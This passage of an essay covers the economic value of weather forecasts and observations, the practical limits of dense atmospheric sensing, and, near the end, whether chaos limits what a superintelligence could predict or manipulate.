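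V = E[ maxₐ E(u(a, θ) | s) ] − maxₐ E[ u(a, θ) ]

Here a is the action, θ is the state of the world, s is the signal and u is the benefit of taking action a in state θ. The first term is the average benefit when the user picks the best action for each signal. The second is the average benefit of the single action that is best without a signal.

V is zero if no signal would change the action. It is never negative for a lone decision-maker who interprets the signal correctly, because that person can always ignore it. But *Value of Information with Sequential Futures Markets* (1981) shows that better information can leave a group better or worse off when its members share risks through futures contracts. For instance, if a forecast of a failed harvest comes out before farmers have insured themselves, nobody will sell them insurance. More data can also do harm when it is misinterpreted. The Met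 Office's forecasts at first got worse with the full set of radio occultation data because its assimilation system gave the data too much weight.

### The cost-loss model

In the simplest model, a forecast user either pays C for protection or risks losing L if a damaging event occurs. If the event has probability p, going without protection costs pL on average, so protection is worth buying when p is greater than C/L.

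Suppose a builder can cover a site for 10, a storm does 100 of damage to an uncovered site, and storms come on 20% of days. C/L is 0.1, which is less than the 0.2 chance of a storm, so without a forecast the builder covers the site every day and spends 10 a day. With perfect foresight, the builder would cover it only on stormy days and spend an average of 2 a day. Perfect foresight is therefore worth 8 a day.

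A forecast with a hit rate of 0.8 (the share of storms that come with a warning) and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 (the share of calm days with a warning) gives warnings on 24% of days, so protection costs 2.4 a day. Storms arrive without warning on 4% of days, which costs another 4 a day. The total is 6.4, a saving of 3.6, or 45% of the value of perfect foresight. If the hit rate rises to 0.9 and the false-alarm rate falls to 0.05, the total drops to 4.2 and the saving rises to about 72% of the value of perfect foresight.

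The same two forecasts have very different values for users who face the same storms and losses but pay more or less for protection:

| Cost of protection | Daily expense without a forecast | Share of perfect value, first forecast | Share of perfect value, better forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0% | 48% |
| 10 | 10 | 45% | 72% |
| 20 | 20 | 70% | 85% |
| 40 | 20 | 53% | 77% |
| 70 | 20 | 0% | 43% |

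Under the first forecast, the chance of a storm is 5.3% even without a warning, so a user whose protection costs 5 should protect every day. The chance is only 67% after a warning, so a user whose protection costs 70 should never protect. The first forecast is therefore worthless to both, but the better forecast gives them nearly half the value of perfect foresight.

### When one forecast is better for everyone

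The second forecast is better for every user in the table. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) worked out when one source of information is at least as good as another for all possible users. His theorem, as stated in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is that source A is at least as good as source B for every decision-maker, whatever their prior beliefs and losses, exactly when B is a noisy version of A. Any strategy that works with B can then also be used with A.

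The two storm forecasts meet this condition. Anyone could turn the better one into the worse one by randomly dropping 12% of its warnings and adding warnings on 6% of the days without one. For events that either happen or don't, Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, showed that the comparison depends only on the two kinds of error, here misses and false alarms.

Many pairs of forecasts have no such ranking. A forecast that warns more readily, with a hit rate of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.3, would cut the builder's expense from 6.4 under the first forecast to 5.3, but it would raise the expense of a user who pays 40 for protection from 13.6 to 18.2. A single skill score therefore cannot show which of two forecasts is worth more. Instruments can sometimes be ranked, since a thermometer with smaller bell-shaped errors is better for everyone than one with larger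 errors. But a network that measures wind better and humidity worse than another may suit some users and not others.

### Why value can rise in steps

In 1984 Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved that, under certain conditions, the first small amount of information is worth almost nothing. *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) generalised the result. A little information hardly changes the user's beliefs, so it hardly changes their action, and slightly adjusting an action that was already the best available gains almost nothing. As a result, people will not buy information in small quantities.

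When a decision is yes-or-no, the first improvements in a forecast can be worth nothing. If the builder's forecast has a false-alarm rate of 0.1, it is worthless at any hit rate up to 0.6, because the chance of a storm on a day without a warning is still at least 10%. Above 0.6, each 0.1 increase in the hit rate saves 1.8 a day.

More data can also add no value after earlier data has helped. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* gives an example with two equally likely states, where the user has to guess the right one and each independent reading is correct three quarters of the time. A second reading is worth nothing, because if it agrees with the first, the user keeps the same guess, and if it disagrees, the two cancel out and switching doesn't help. The table extends the example to five readings.

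| Readings | Information about the state | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bits | 50% |
| 1 | 0.19 bits | 75% |
| 2 | 0.33 bits | 75% |
| 3 | 0.45 bits | 84% |
| 4 | 0.54 bits | 84% |
| 5 | 0.61 bits | 90% |

Only every other reading improves the user's guesses, even though each one adds to what the user knows. *More Nonconcavities in Information Processing Functions* finds a similar pattern when signals improve smoothly, with a kink in their value wherever the user switches to a different action.

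The Radner–Stiglitz result has exceptions. A user who is initially undecided between two actions can benefit from even a little information. In the storm example, this is the user who pays 20 for protection. The share of a perfect forecast's value that this user gets is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate.

The result also depends on how information arrives. A source that gives the builder a perfect forecast on 1% of days and nothing on the rest saves 0.08 a day, which is 1% of the value of perfect foresight. A source that moves the builder's estimate every day from 20% to either 19% or 21% saves nothing. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, proves that if information always comes in the form most useful for the decision, even the first unit has value, and each further unit adds no more than the one before. If it comes in the least useful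 form, the first unit is almost always worthless. This is a reason to aim measurements at particular decisions instead of at average accuracy.

Most of the steps smooth out across many users with different costs and losses. They remain when many people act on the same threshold, such as the one for issuing an official warning.

### Hurricane forecasts

*The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts* (Molina and Rudik, 2024) covers all 31 hurricanes that hit the continental United States between 2005 and 2022. It reconstructs each county's wind forecasts for one to three days before landfall, including their uncertainty. Federal spending on protection, such as evacuations and temporary levees, barely responded to forecasts below 20 m/s (hurricane strength officially begins at 33 m/s). Compared with counties where the forecast was under 5 m/s, those with a forecast of 20–25 m/s received about $4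 million more, and those above 30 m/s received $36 million more. Correcting a county's forecast from 22 to 32 m/s therefore brings it about $32 million more, compared with almost nothing for a correction from 10 to 15 m/s.

The study then compared counties in the same state, during the same hurricane, that had similar wind and rain but different forecast errors. Where the wind forecast was 8–10 m/s too low, damage was about $220 million higher per county. Forecasts that were too high slightly reduced damage, but they may have caused unnecessary precautions, which the study did not measure.

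Hurricane costs rose roughly with the square of the error in forecast wind speed. If σ is the typical error, reducing it slightly saves 2βσ per m/s, where β is about $5.5 million in counties that get hurricane-force winds. At the average σ of 1.4 m/s, that is about $15 million per m/s for each county and hurricane. Molina and Rudik found no benefit in other counties.

In 2007, the government began a programme to improve hurricane wind forecasts. Errors in these forecasts had been shrinking by about 0.4% a year, and have shrunk by 3% a year since. Molina and Rudik estimate that the faster progress cut the total cost of hurricanes by 19%, or $2 billion per hurricane. The programme spent about $250 million between 2009 and 2019.

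The estimate is less certain than it looks. Molina and Rudik put the saving at 5% in their 2022 version and at $5 billion per hurricane in their 2023 version. They assume that people choose the best level of protection for the forecast they receive, which lets them include the cost of unrecorded precautions. They also assume that the slow progress before 2007 would otherwise have continued. Still, even a tenth of the estimated saving over the 26 hurricanes since 2007 comes to about $5 billion, some 20 times what the programme spent, although satellites and research outside its budget also contributed.

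### Heat, cold and mortality

Forecasts of ordinary temperatures also save lives. *Fatal Errors* (Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine, 2023) combined records of all US deaths over twelve years with weather forecasts. Because deaths rose when the forecast was too mild but did not fall when it was too extreme, the two kinds of error do not cancel out, and smaller errors mean fewer deaths. It estimates that halving the errors would save 2,200 lives a year.

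*More accurate weather forecast and mortality* estimates that the public would be willing to pay $112 billion over the rest of the century for more accurate day-ahead forecasts. It notes that this far exceeds the National Weather Service's budget of about $1 billion a year, but that compares a total with a yearly cost. Spread evenly over 77 years, $112 billion is about $1.5 billion a year, though discounting future benefits would make the yearly figure higher.

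The total allows for the cost of responding to forecasts, such as cancelling outdoor work. A 2022 version of the study estimated 1,700 lives saved and a benefit of $16 billion each year before those costs, so the costs probably offset much of the benefit.

If errors double every 1.5 to 2.3 days, halving them would add that much forecast time. At the historical rate of a day per decade, this would take 15 to 23 years.

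### Surface observations

In a study for the World Bank, *The Value of Surface-based Meteorological Observation Data* (2021), Kull, Riishojgaard and colleagues estimated the value of better observations. According to WMO's *New study shows socio-economic benefits of weather observations*, collecting more surface data and sharing it internationally would bring more than $5 billion a year in benefits, not counting lives saved.

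Brookings' *It's critical that we invest in better global weather and climate observations* compares this gain with the $160 billion a year that weather and climate forecasts already provide. The gain would be about 3% of that value, but Brookings puts it at 26 times the cost, which implies spending of about $190 million a year. Such an estimate has to work out how much the added readings improve forecasts and how much money that improvement is worth, and an error in either step affects the result. The hurricane and mortality studies are more direct because they start from recorded damage and deaths.

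Much of the benefit of a new station goes to other countries, because forecasts beyond three or four days need observations from the whole world. A poor country that pays for its own weather balloons therefore gets only part of their benefit. This is a good reason for richer countries to share the cost, and Kull and colleagues call surface observations a "critical public good".

### Where the next improvement is worth most

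As long as errors are still small and the model is good, halving the error in the starting state both halves the error of tomorrow's forecast and makes the forecast last one doubling time longer. How much each improvement is worth depends on what people can do with it.

Once people act on tomorrow's forecast, the return on improving it falls quickly. If costs rise with the square of the error, the first halving of the error removes three quarters of the original cost, and the second removes three sixteenths. By the square-root rule, the second halving takes four times as many additional sensors as the first, so each one saves a sixteenth as much as a sensor added for the first halving.

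A longer forecast is valuable when people need the extra time to act. If a town takes three days to put up a temporary levee, even a perfect forecast for tomorrow comes too late. If the levee has the same costs and risks as the builder's cover, a three-day forecast with a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 provides 45% of the value of perfect foresight. Molina and Rudik cite work by Vaibhav Anand showing that early forecasts reduce traffic accidents in winter storms. But they also cite a finding that seasonal hurricane forecasts do not seem to affect options prices, so a long lead time does not guarantee that anyone uses a forecast.

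Giving existing forecasts to people who have none can be worth more than improving the forecasts. In the storm example, a builder who starts receiving the first forecast saves 3.6 a day, while one who already has it saves another 2.2 if both its error rates halve. When everyone has the same amount at stake, the improvement is worth more in total only if existing users outnumber potential new ones by more than about 1.6 to 1. That may well be the case in a rich country, where nearly everyone can look up a forecast.

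Delivery can also fail after observations improve. PreventionWeb's *The value of surface-based meteorological observation data* warns that the benefits will appear only where systems exist to turn the data into useful information. None of the estimates above measures the value of delivery separately, so comparing it with the value of better accuracy depends on the model. Better delivery is probably worth more wherever people have no usable warning of storms or heat. Where warnings already reach nearly everyone, an improvement is worth most if it changes whether a warning goes out or gives people time to do something they otherwise could not.

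## How densely the atmosphere and ocean could be measured

ECMWF receives about 800 million observations a day. After quality control, about 60 million are available to its forecasting system, most of them from some 90 satellite instruments, according to ECMWF's *Observations*. The rest of the world's network is small by comparison, with more than 10,000 land weather stations, roughly 1,000 sites that launch balloons, a few thousand airliners that report wind and temperature, and more than 1,000 drifting buoys. At a spacing of 300 km, the whole ocean has about 4,000 Argo floats. ECMWF's *From space to forecast* explains that these instruments are important despite their small numbers because weather centres use them to detect biases in the satellite data.

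Nearly 200 national weather services and several space agencies share the cost of observing the atmosphere and ocean, so any total is rough. GeoXO, the American geostationary satellite programme for the 2030s, had an original budget of $19.6 billion, or about $650 million a year over 30 years. That covers one country and one type of orbit, so the worldwide total is probably several billion dollars a year.

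### Gaps on land and cuts in the budget

The WMO's minimum standard, the Global Basic Observing Network (GBON), requires hourly reports from surface stations no more than 200 km apart and recommends 100 km, according to EUCOS, the European network's coordinating programme. About 3,700 stations spaced 200 km apart would cover all the world's land. The world has well over twice that many, but they are in the wrong places or their data are not shared.

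The Systematic Observations Financing Facility (SOFF), a UN fund, pays for stations in the least developed countries and small island states. Only 9% of the required surface stations and 13% of the balloon stations there meet the standard, according to SOFF's *Annual Programme Narrative Progress Report* (2026). In 39 fragile and conflict-affected states, only seven surface stations report. Stein cites a 2020 estimate that closing the gap would take more than 2,000 new or repaired stations.

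SOFF is spending $11.1 million on a Pacific project with nine new surface stations and two balloon stations, or about $1 million each. At that price, 2,000 stations would cost $2 billion. Most would probably cost less, because building on remote islands is expensive and many stations only need repair. By April 2026, donors had pledged $152.5 million, and SOFF needed another $150 million by 2027. IISD reports that SOFF also hopes to raise $200 million through a bond that would bring 30 countries up to the standard. In the Solomon Islands, crews must also clear unexploded Second World War bombs from the sites before starting work, according to WMO's *SOFF in Action* (2026).

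ECMWF's experiments for SOFF found that filling the gaps in observations could cut short-range forecast errors by more than 30% in Africa and up to 20% in the Pacific islands. Results from follow-up work on forecasts one to five days ahead are not yet available. The gains may well shrink with lead time, as the gains from radio occultation did.

Meanwhile, the White House budget office ordered deep cuts to the GeoXO satellite programme in April 2025, according to *White House Satellite Cuts Could Endanger Weather Data* (Zhang, 2026). *Trump Admin Cuts to Satellite Program Could Undermine Weather Forecasting* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that the programme now has four satellites instead of six, two instruments instead of five and a budget of $13 billion. Each satellite will do less than previously planned but cost about the same, roughly $3.3 billion. Federal auditors could not tell whether the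 new satellites would match the present ones.

The balloon cuts of 2025 lasted longer than planned. Large areas from the Great Plains westwards missed their morning launches for months, until the weather service restored the standard schedule on 1 November 2026. Gerard (2026), in *NWS resumes normal morning balloon releases at CONUS upper air sites*, reports mixed evidence that the cuts harmed computer forecasts and says Alaska still has serious gaps. The administration proposed cutting $1.3 billion from NOAA's 2027 budget, but a Senate draft would instead keep funding flat or raise it slightly, according to Gerard (2026) in *Senate releases draft of bill and associated documents*.

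### Balloons that steer

Eyre (2014), in *Cost-Benefit Studies for Observing Systems*, proposed ranking instruments by how much they improve forecasts per unit of cost. An ordinary weather balloon is expensive because it carries a few hundred dollars' worth of equipment up once and usually loses it.

The Californian company WindBorne flies balloons that stay up for days or weeks. They drop ballast to rise and vent gas to sink, which lets them choose among winds blowing in different directions. *Assessing the Impact of WindBorne Balloons on the February 2026 AR* (Burg, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 2,000 of them collected over 36,000 vertical profiles in the winter of 2025–26. That is about 18 profiles per balloon, so a balloon saves money if it costs less than 18 ordinary launches. *WindBorne Atlas* (Hutchinson, 2026) claims much more data per dollar, especially over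 the ocean, but gives no price.

WindBorne's balloon sensors are good. *The Design and Performance of Meteorological Sensors for WindBorne Global Sounding Balloons* (Spisak, Riedel and colleagues, 2026) reports that balloons launched together agree to within about 0.25 °C in temperature and 0.4 m/s in wind. The balloons also matched standard instruments within the expected uncertainty in side-by-side launches with the Scripps Institution of Oceanography. Most of the researchers work for WindBorne, though Scripps and NOAA scientists took part.

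The effect on forecasts is less clear. Hutchinson reports that when NOAA reran its global model with the balloon data, errors in the 500 hPa height fell by 1–3% four to seven days ahead. If errors double every 1.5 to 2.3 days, this reduction extends a forecast by between half an hour and two and a half hours. Hurricane track errors fell by up to 18% at one lead time, but that is the best of several figures.

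Burg and colleagues, most of them also from WindBorne, used the company's AI model to test forecasts of a single blizzard in February 2026. Leaving out the company's balloons moved the average forecast track by no more than 20 km, and leaving out ordinary weather balloons or a microwave satellite instrument had similarly small effects. When the researchers scored the forecasts against ERA5, adding WindBorne's data worsened more ensemble members than it improved. They point out that ERA5 does not use the balloon data, which may have biased the comparison.

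The balloons also avoid rain and ice, and in July 2026 they normally stopped descending 1,500 to 2,000 m above the ground, so they miss much of the air where storms form. WindBorne is testing small dropsondes to fill that gap. Drones could also fill it. They can repeatedly profile the lowest few kilometres and land to be reused, but they need permission to fly and protection from ice.

### Phones, home stations and small satellites

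Phones are a cheap source of pressure readings because people have already bought them. Over half a billion phones can measure air pressure, according to *Impacts of Assimilating Smartphone Pressure Observations on Forecast Skill*. The readings are poor, partly because pressure falls by about 1 hPa for every 8 m of height and phones change height as people carry them. Zhang (2025), in *Smartphone Pressure Data*, used machine learning to cut the average error from 3.1 to 0.9 hPa, which is still the pressure difference across two or three floors of a building. In one Beijing hailstorm, phones supplied tens of times as many readings per square kilometre as weather stations, and using those readings improved a score for heavy-rain forecasts by 3–12%.

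*Collecting and Processing of Barometric Data from Smartphones* reports that a Danish trial collected six million phone readings in seven weeks but discarded most of them in quality checks. *Assimilation of surface pressure observations from personal weather stations in AROME-France* (Demortier, Mandement and colleagues, 2024) reports that Météo-France also had to correct and thin out readings from home weather stations before using them. Phones and home stations cluster in cities and measure only surface conditions, so they are more useful for forecasting thunderstorms a few hours ahead than weather a week ahead.

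Drifting buoys cost a few thousand dollars each and measure pressure where there are no phones to do so. Small satellites can add radio occultation profiles over the whole globe, and NOAA bought more of these profiles from two companies in autumn 2025. But the satellites' data need close monitoring. That same autumn, ECMWF stopped using data from a small European satellite after its biases shifted unexpectedly.

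### A sensor in every cubic kilometre

The lowest 10 km of the atmosphere holds about 5 billion cubic kilometres of air. Placing one sensor in each cubic kilometre would take about 5 billion sensors, and each halving of the spacing between them would require eight times as many.

The company ENSCO proposed something like this in the early 2000s. *Assessing the Forecast Impacts of Simulated GEMS Observations*, by Dreher, Manobianco and colleagues, describes a vast wireless network of tiny probes that float for hours to days. *Global Environmental Micro Sensors Test Operations in the Natural Environment*, by Adams, Buza and colleagues, reports that the probes had to become small helium balloons to stay up for long.

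Suppose each probe weighs 1 gram, costs $1 including launch, uses a milliwatt and lasts ten days, all far better than anything now flying. Suppose it also sends 100 bits each time an eddy as wide as the distance between probes turns over.

| Spacing | Probes aloft | Cost per year | Power | Data rate | Fallen hardware per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 5 million | $180 million | 5 kW | 50 kbit/s | 180 tonnes |
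| 1 km | 5 billion | $180 billion | 5 MW | 230 Mbit/s | 180,000 tonnes |
| 100 m | 5 trillion | $180 trillion | 5 GW | 1.1 Tbit/s | 180 million tonnes |
| 1 m | 5 × 10¹⁸ | $1.8 × 10²⁰ | 5 million GW | 23 million Tbit/s | 180 trillion tonnes |

Power and data are manageable down to 100 m spacing, but replacing the probes is not. Floating one gram takes about a litre of helium, so even the 1 km network would use roughly the world's entire helium output. Hydrogen could replace the helium.

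Real networks can space probes farther apart horizontally than vertically, because weather systems are much wider than they are tall. A network with probes 50 km apart horizontally and 500 m apart vertically would need only about 4 million of them.

### Where the spending stops paying

The 10 km network would send about 43 million readings a day, not far below the 60 million now available to ECMWF. If it matched today's accuracy, each further tenfold cut in error would require 100 times as many probes under the square-root rule. The table compares the extra forecast time from each step, with and without a real limit near two weeks. The small gains under a real limit come from the turnover times of the newly measured eddies.

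| Spacing | Cost per year | Time added if the limit is real | Time added if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 km | $18 billion | 3–5 days | 3–5 days |
| 460 m | $1.8 trillion | about 2 hours | 3.3 days |
| 100 m | $180 trillion | about half an hour | 3.3 days |

Further improvements in forecasts and warnings could be worth about $30 billion a year, according to PreventionWeb. The first step could be worth its cost if it delivered most of that benefit. At a dollar per probe, the second step would cost 60 times the whole benefit, so it would not be worthwhile under either view.

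The dispute over the intrinsic limit would affect budget decisions only if probes became much cheaper. At one cent each, the second step would cost $18 billion a year, which might be reasonable for three more days of prediction but hardly for two more hours.

Errors that the probes share would shrink these gains. WindBorne subtracts between 0.5 and 3 °C from its daytime temperatures to correct for sunlight heating the sensor. If that correction were 10% wrong, every daytime reading would be off by up to 0.3 °C in the same direction.

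### Disturbance, delay and noise

Sensors change the air around them. WindBorne hangs its thermometer more than 9 m below the balloon to avoid the balloon's influence, but that would be impossible with another balloon every metre. A milliwatt per cubic metre is also about ten times the rate at which friction dissipates energy there, using the earlier figure for eddies. Solar cells would take most of this energy from sunlight that would have warmed the ground or air anyway, but it would now heat the air around each probe. The readings could still correctly describe the disturbed air, but the forecast model would then have to simulate the probes as well as the weather.

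Speed is a tighter constraint. WindBorne usually delivers readings within 15 minutes. That is soon enough for eddies 1 km wide, which turn over in 36 minutes, but too late for 100 m eddies, which last eight minutes. Its balloons also climb at only about 1 m/s, so a 10 km profile takes nearly three hours. Global forecasting is even slower, because ECMWF waits about four hours for observations to arrive. Measuring small eddies would be useful only if the forecasting system finished within minutes.

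Satellites avoid the litter, but their measurements get noisier as they get more detailed. A microwave instrument measures the air in patches perhaps 30 km wide. To measure patches 1 km wide, it would need an antenna 30 times as wide, and a single scanning beam would have only 1/900 as much time for each patch. Random noise falls with the square root of the viewing time, so it would rise 30-fold, from 0.5 °C to 15 °C. More beams or more satellites can make up for the lost time, but they do little for vertical detail, because the radiation reaching the satellite comes from a layer several kilometres thick.

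Seawater blocks radio waves, so satellites can measure only the ocean's surface, and floats must surface to send their data. But the ocean changes slowly enough for sparse readings to stay useful. Covering it with floats 50 km apart would take about 144,000 of them. If each float cost $25,000 and lasted five years, the network would cost about $720 million a year, far less than a dense network in the air. Unpredictable winds would still limit how much the floats could improve El Niño forecasts.

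### Airspace and consent

In October 2025 an object hit the windshield of a United Airlines Boeing 737 at 36,000 feet over Utah, spraying the pilots with glass and cutting the captain's arm. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, WindBorne lost contact with a balloon nearby at about the same time. The object was almost certainly that balloon, though the report does not say so.

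WindBorne had only about 90 balloons aloft that December. An airliner sweeps through roughly 10,000 cubic metres of air per second, so it would hit a probe about every 28 hours of flight if probes were 1 km apart, and about every 100 seconds if they were 100 m apart. One-gram probes would each do far less damage than a WindBorne balloon, but regulators would want proof that engines could ingest them safely.

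International aviation rules generally require permission to fly an unmanned balloon over another country, with an exemption for light ones used only for meteorology. Governments might not extend that exemption to billions of foreign devices with radios, since these could also carry cameras or microphones. If the networks are privately owned, public forecasters may receive only part of the data. WindBorne makes roughly 30,000 soundings a month, and NOAA receives about 3,300 of them in real time.

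Phones raise the issue of consent more directly, because their pressure readings reveal altitude, and a series of readings linked to locations can show a person's daily movements, as Nextgov's *How Phones Can Help Predict Thunderstorms* (2016) points out. An app can ask its users for permission, but the operators of a network with a sensor every metre could not ask everyone affected, because the probes would drift through streets and open windows.

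### What could be built

Ordinary budgets could pay for bringing the poorest countries up to the GBON standard within ten years. Building the stations would cost $2 billion or less, and running them would cost extra. The number of steerable balloons could also grow quickly. WindBorne had 90 aloft in December 2025 and over 600 in June 2026. Ten times as many would supply about 10,000 profiles a day, or one for every square 225 km on a side, including over the oceans. Even so, the results so far suggest that the added data would extend forecasts by hours rather than days.

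An automated industry could build much denser networks. The 1 km network needs about 180 billion probes a year, and factories already make over a trillion computer chips a year, so manufacturing would be less of an obstacle than launching the probes, keeping them out of engines and finding a material for them that decays. At a spacing of 100 m, the fallen hardware would weigh more than a third as much as the world's current annual plastic production. Cheap robotic labour might make that network affordable, but its data would still last no longer than eight minutes.

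Gram-sized probes could not work 1 m apart because of the heat they would release and the gas they would need. Silicon specks a hundredth of a millimetre wide would avoid the weight problem, since they would take about two weeks to fall 10 km and 5 × 10¹⁸ of them would weigh only some 6,000 tonnes. But each speck could collect only billionths of a watt in full sun, and nothing at night. It would also be far too small for an ordinary radio antenna, and would have only about 20 seconds to send each reading before the eddy it described was gone.

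## What the limits imply for a superintelligence

Machines much cleverer than people might make sensors cheap enough to fill the sky, but readings from small eddies would still go out of date within minutes. Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that chaos therefore limits the abilities of any intelligence. They define a superintelligence as something with unlimited thinking power, memory and computing that still has to obey the laws of physics. Their essay introduces an investigation by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI.

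### The argument for a ceiling

Heninger and Johnson are responding to Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intellect that knew every force and every position in nature and could calculate the whole future from them. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. Some uncertainty always remains because instruments have finite precision, theories may fail outside the conditions in which they have been tested, and heat and quantum effects disturb everything at the smallest scales. A superintelligence could remove some of this uncertainty, but its forecasts would lengthen only with the logarithm of the improvement, and they would stop lengthening once only the uncertainty from heat and quantum effects remained. Heninger and Johnson conclude that intelligence is much less useful in such systems because plans depend on predictions.

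*AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) compares three games. Almost anyone can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a superintelligence could not play it better. Chess left plenty of room to improve on the best human play, as computers have shown since 1997. The report argues that pinball is so hard to predict that no player, however intelligent, can plan more than a few bounces ahead.

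### Twelve bounces

Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works out the number for a simplified machine with a flat, frictionless board. A ball bounces between three round disks of radius R, separated by gaps of width L. Suppose the ball could be on either of two parallel paths, a tiny distance d apart. Because the disk is curved, the two paths meet its surface at angles that differ by at least d/R. The bounce doubles this difference, so by the time the ball has crossed the gap to the next disk, the paths are at least

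2Ld/R

apart. With a radius of 2 cm and gaps of 5 cm, the uncertainty grows at least fivefold per bounce. After 12 bounces, an uncertainty of one atom's width (10⁻¹⁰ m) has become 2.4 cm. If one path then hits the centre of a disk, the other misses the disk altogether.

| Uncertainty at the start | Bounces until it reaches 2.4 cm |
|---|---|
| 0.1 mm | 3 |
| 0.001 mm | 6 |
| 0.00006 mm | 8 |
| One atom's width | 12 |
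| 10⁻¹⁷ m | 22 |

Ten times the precision extends a prediction by only 1.4 bounces. AI Impacts suggests that a superintelligence with better cameras and machining might outdo people after about 8 bounces. Going from 8 bounces to 12 would take 625 times the precision.

The minimum uncertainty of one atom's width is less firm than the essay suggests. Heninger cites Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which the uncertainties in an object's position and momentum multiply to at least about 5 × 10⁻³⁵ joule-seconds. For an 80 g steel ball that takes a twentieth of a second to cross each gap, this allows an uncertainty in position as small as about 10⁻¹⁷ m, enough to predict about 22 bounces. The vibrating atoms in the disks would probably ruin the forecast sooner. But even if they didn't, reducing the uncertainty ten-million-fold would add only ten bounces, so Heninger's main point still holds.

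AI Impacts is also too pessimistic when it calls weather prediction beyond 10 days impossible. Ten days is roughly the practical limit, and the intrinsic limit is longer.

### What intelligence can add without new sensors

Forecast range grows with the logarithm of the starting state's precision, but a forecaster can also improve other things, such as the model. By the measure Craig and Selz use, a perfect model and a nearly perfect starting state would together extend ECMWF's forecasts from about seven days to 13. A superintelligence could therefore gain at most about six days if the two-week limit is real. At the historical rate of one day per decade, a gain of six days would take about sixty years.

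Better models would supply one or two of those days. Learning from old data has already let ECMWF's AI model forecast most of a day further ahead without new instruments. The rest has to come from a more accurate starting state. Better inference from existing readings and better choices of what to measure would both help, but neither can recover information that no instrument has recorded, and recent targeted flights have improved forecasts by only a few per cent. A superintelligence would probably need new sensors for much of the remaining gain, and it might well invent them.

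Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, made a similar claim to Heninger and Johnson's in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He wrote that even incredibly powerful AI could generally predict a chaotic system only marginally further ahead than people and computers can today. His example is three bodies moving under one another's gravity, where he says even an enormous increase in computing power adds little to the forecast. This would be too pessimistic if the starting positions were specified exactly, because a computer can carry extra digits with little extra computation, as Schötz and Boers did with Lorenz's equations. With real planets or real air, the precision of the measurements limits the forecast, and computing can't make the measurements more precise.

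Amodei lists chaos among the limits on the returns to intelligence, along with shortages of data and the slow pace of experiments. He expects intelligent systems to get around many of these limits over time, for instance by building tools to collect the missing data.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, sounds more optimistic. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, he conjectured in his Nobel lecture that a learning algorithm can efficiently discover and model any pattern found in nature. His conjecture is compatible with a limit on how far ahead we can forecast. GraphCast learned the patterns of the weather very well, yet small errors in its starting state still grow exponentially.

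### Which systems are chaotic enough to matter

Chaos limits a plan only if errors grow quickly compared with the time the plan takes. AI Impacts suspects that the slow churning of the Earth's mantle is chaotic, but thinks errors there take at least 100,000 years to grow appreciably, which is too slow to affect predictions for the next century. Earthquakes are hard to predict mainly because nobody can see inside a fault and because rocks break much faster than the mantle moves. Solar storms are a better example of chaos that could limit a plan, since they come from turbulence in the Sun's atmosphere.

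The evidence that societies are chaotic is thin. Traffic can flow chaotically, though engineers design roads to prevent it. Markets are hard to predict, but AI Impacts thinks this is mostly because traders exploit any pattern they find until it disappears. In *Has chaos theory found any useful application in the social sciences?*, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon pointed out that even in economics, few records are long and accurate enough to test for chaos. *Applications of Chaos* (2024) notes more generally that nobody can be completely sure a physical system is chaotic and not just misunderstood. Amodei suspects that the economy is a bit like a chaotic system, but he also reports the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's counterargument that companies such as Walmart and Uber may now know enough about consumers to outdo any decentralised process.

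Heninger and Johnson's *Chaos in Humans* (AI Impacts, 2023) focuses mainly on the brain and collects evidence about chaos at every scale. In one set of coupled neurons from guinea pigs, uncertainty doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds. The human retina responds regularly to a slowly flashing light, but its response becomes chaotic above about 15 flashes a second. Neurons in a rabbit's olfactory bulb normally fire chaotically, then settle into a regular rhythm when the rabbit smells an odor it has learned. Researchers disagree about whether the normal electrical activity of the whole brain is chaotic or merely noisy. Epileptic seizures are clearly chaotic, with uncertainty doubling every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. If ordinary thought behaved the same way, a brain scan a million times more precise would extend a detailed prediction by only six to ten seconds.

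Chaos in the brain does not make people unpredictable in general, and AI Impacts calls the strong version of the claim "clearly false". Nobody can predict which neurons will fire in a commuter's brain ten seconds from now, but her colleagues have a good idea of when she will arrive at work. Other parts of the nervous system are extremely regular. Nautilus' *Your Brain Is On the Brink of Chaos* (2014) describes how the 40,000 neurons that control a heart can keep it beating for a decade or more after a transplant, without outside control. Heninger and Johnson also admit that they cannot show an unbroken chain of chaos from atoms to behaviour. They suggest that evolution would have removed chaos from the brain if it were useless, but evolution has little reason to remove a useless trait that does no harm.

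AI Impacts infers that a superintelligence might find people harder to manipulate than many fear, because it could not simulate a particular person and test messages on the copy. This seems right about exact, long-term control, but it offers little reassurance about persuasion. A fraudster who sends a million messages needs to know only roughly how many people will reply, and a salesman can adjust his pitch after every answer. AI Impacts says it has not yet made the obvious check of how well the most effective human brainwashing works.

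Chaos might also prevent anyone from copying a brain accurately enough to reproduce its future behaviour. Heninger and Johnson think human-level AI could therefore be harder to build than expected. But a copy could think like a human without repeating one person's exact thoughts, and the AI systems built since 2023 do not copy brains.

### Steering instead of predicting

Critics of the pinball essay objected that predicting the path of an untouched ball has little to do with playing well, which Heninger had partly conceded. Professional players catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to them, and avoid the parts of the board where it moves chaotically. We can therefore infer almost nothing about the highest possible score from the 12-bounce limit. The critics asked whether a limit of 1,200 bounces would have changed the conclusion.

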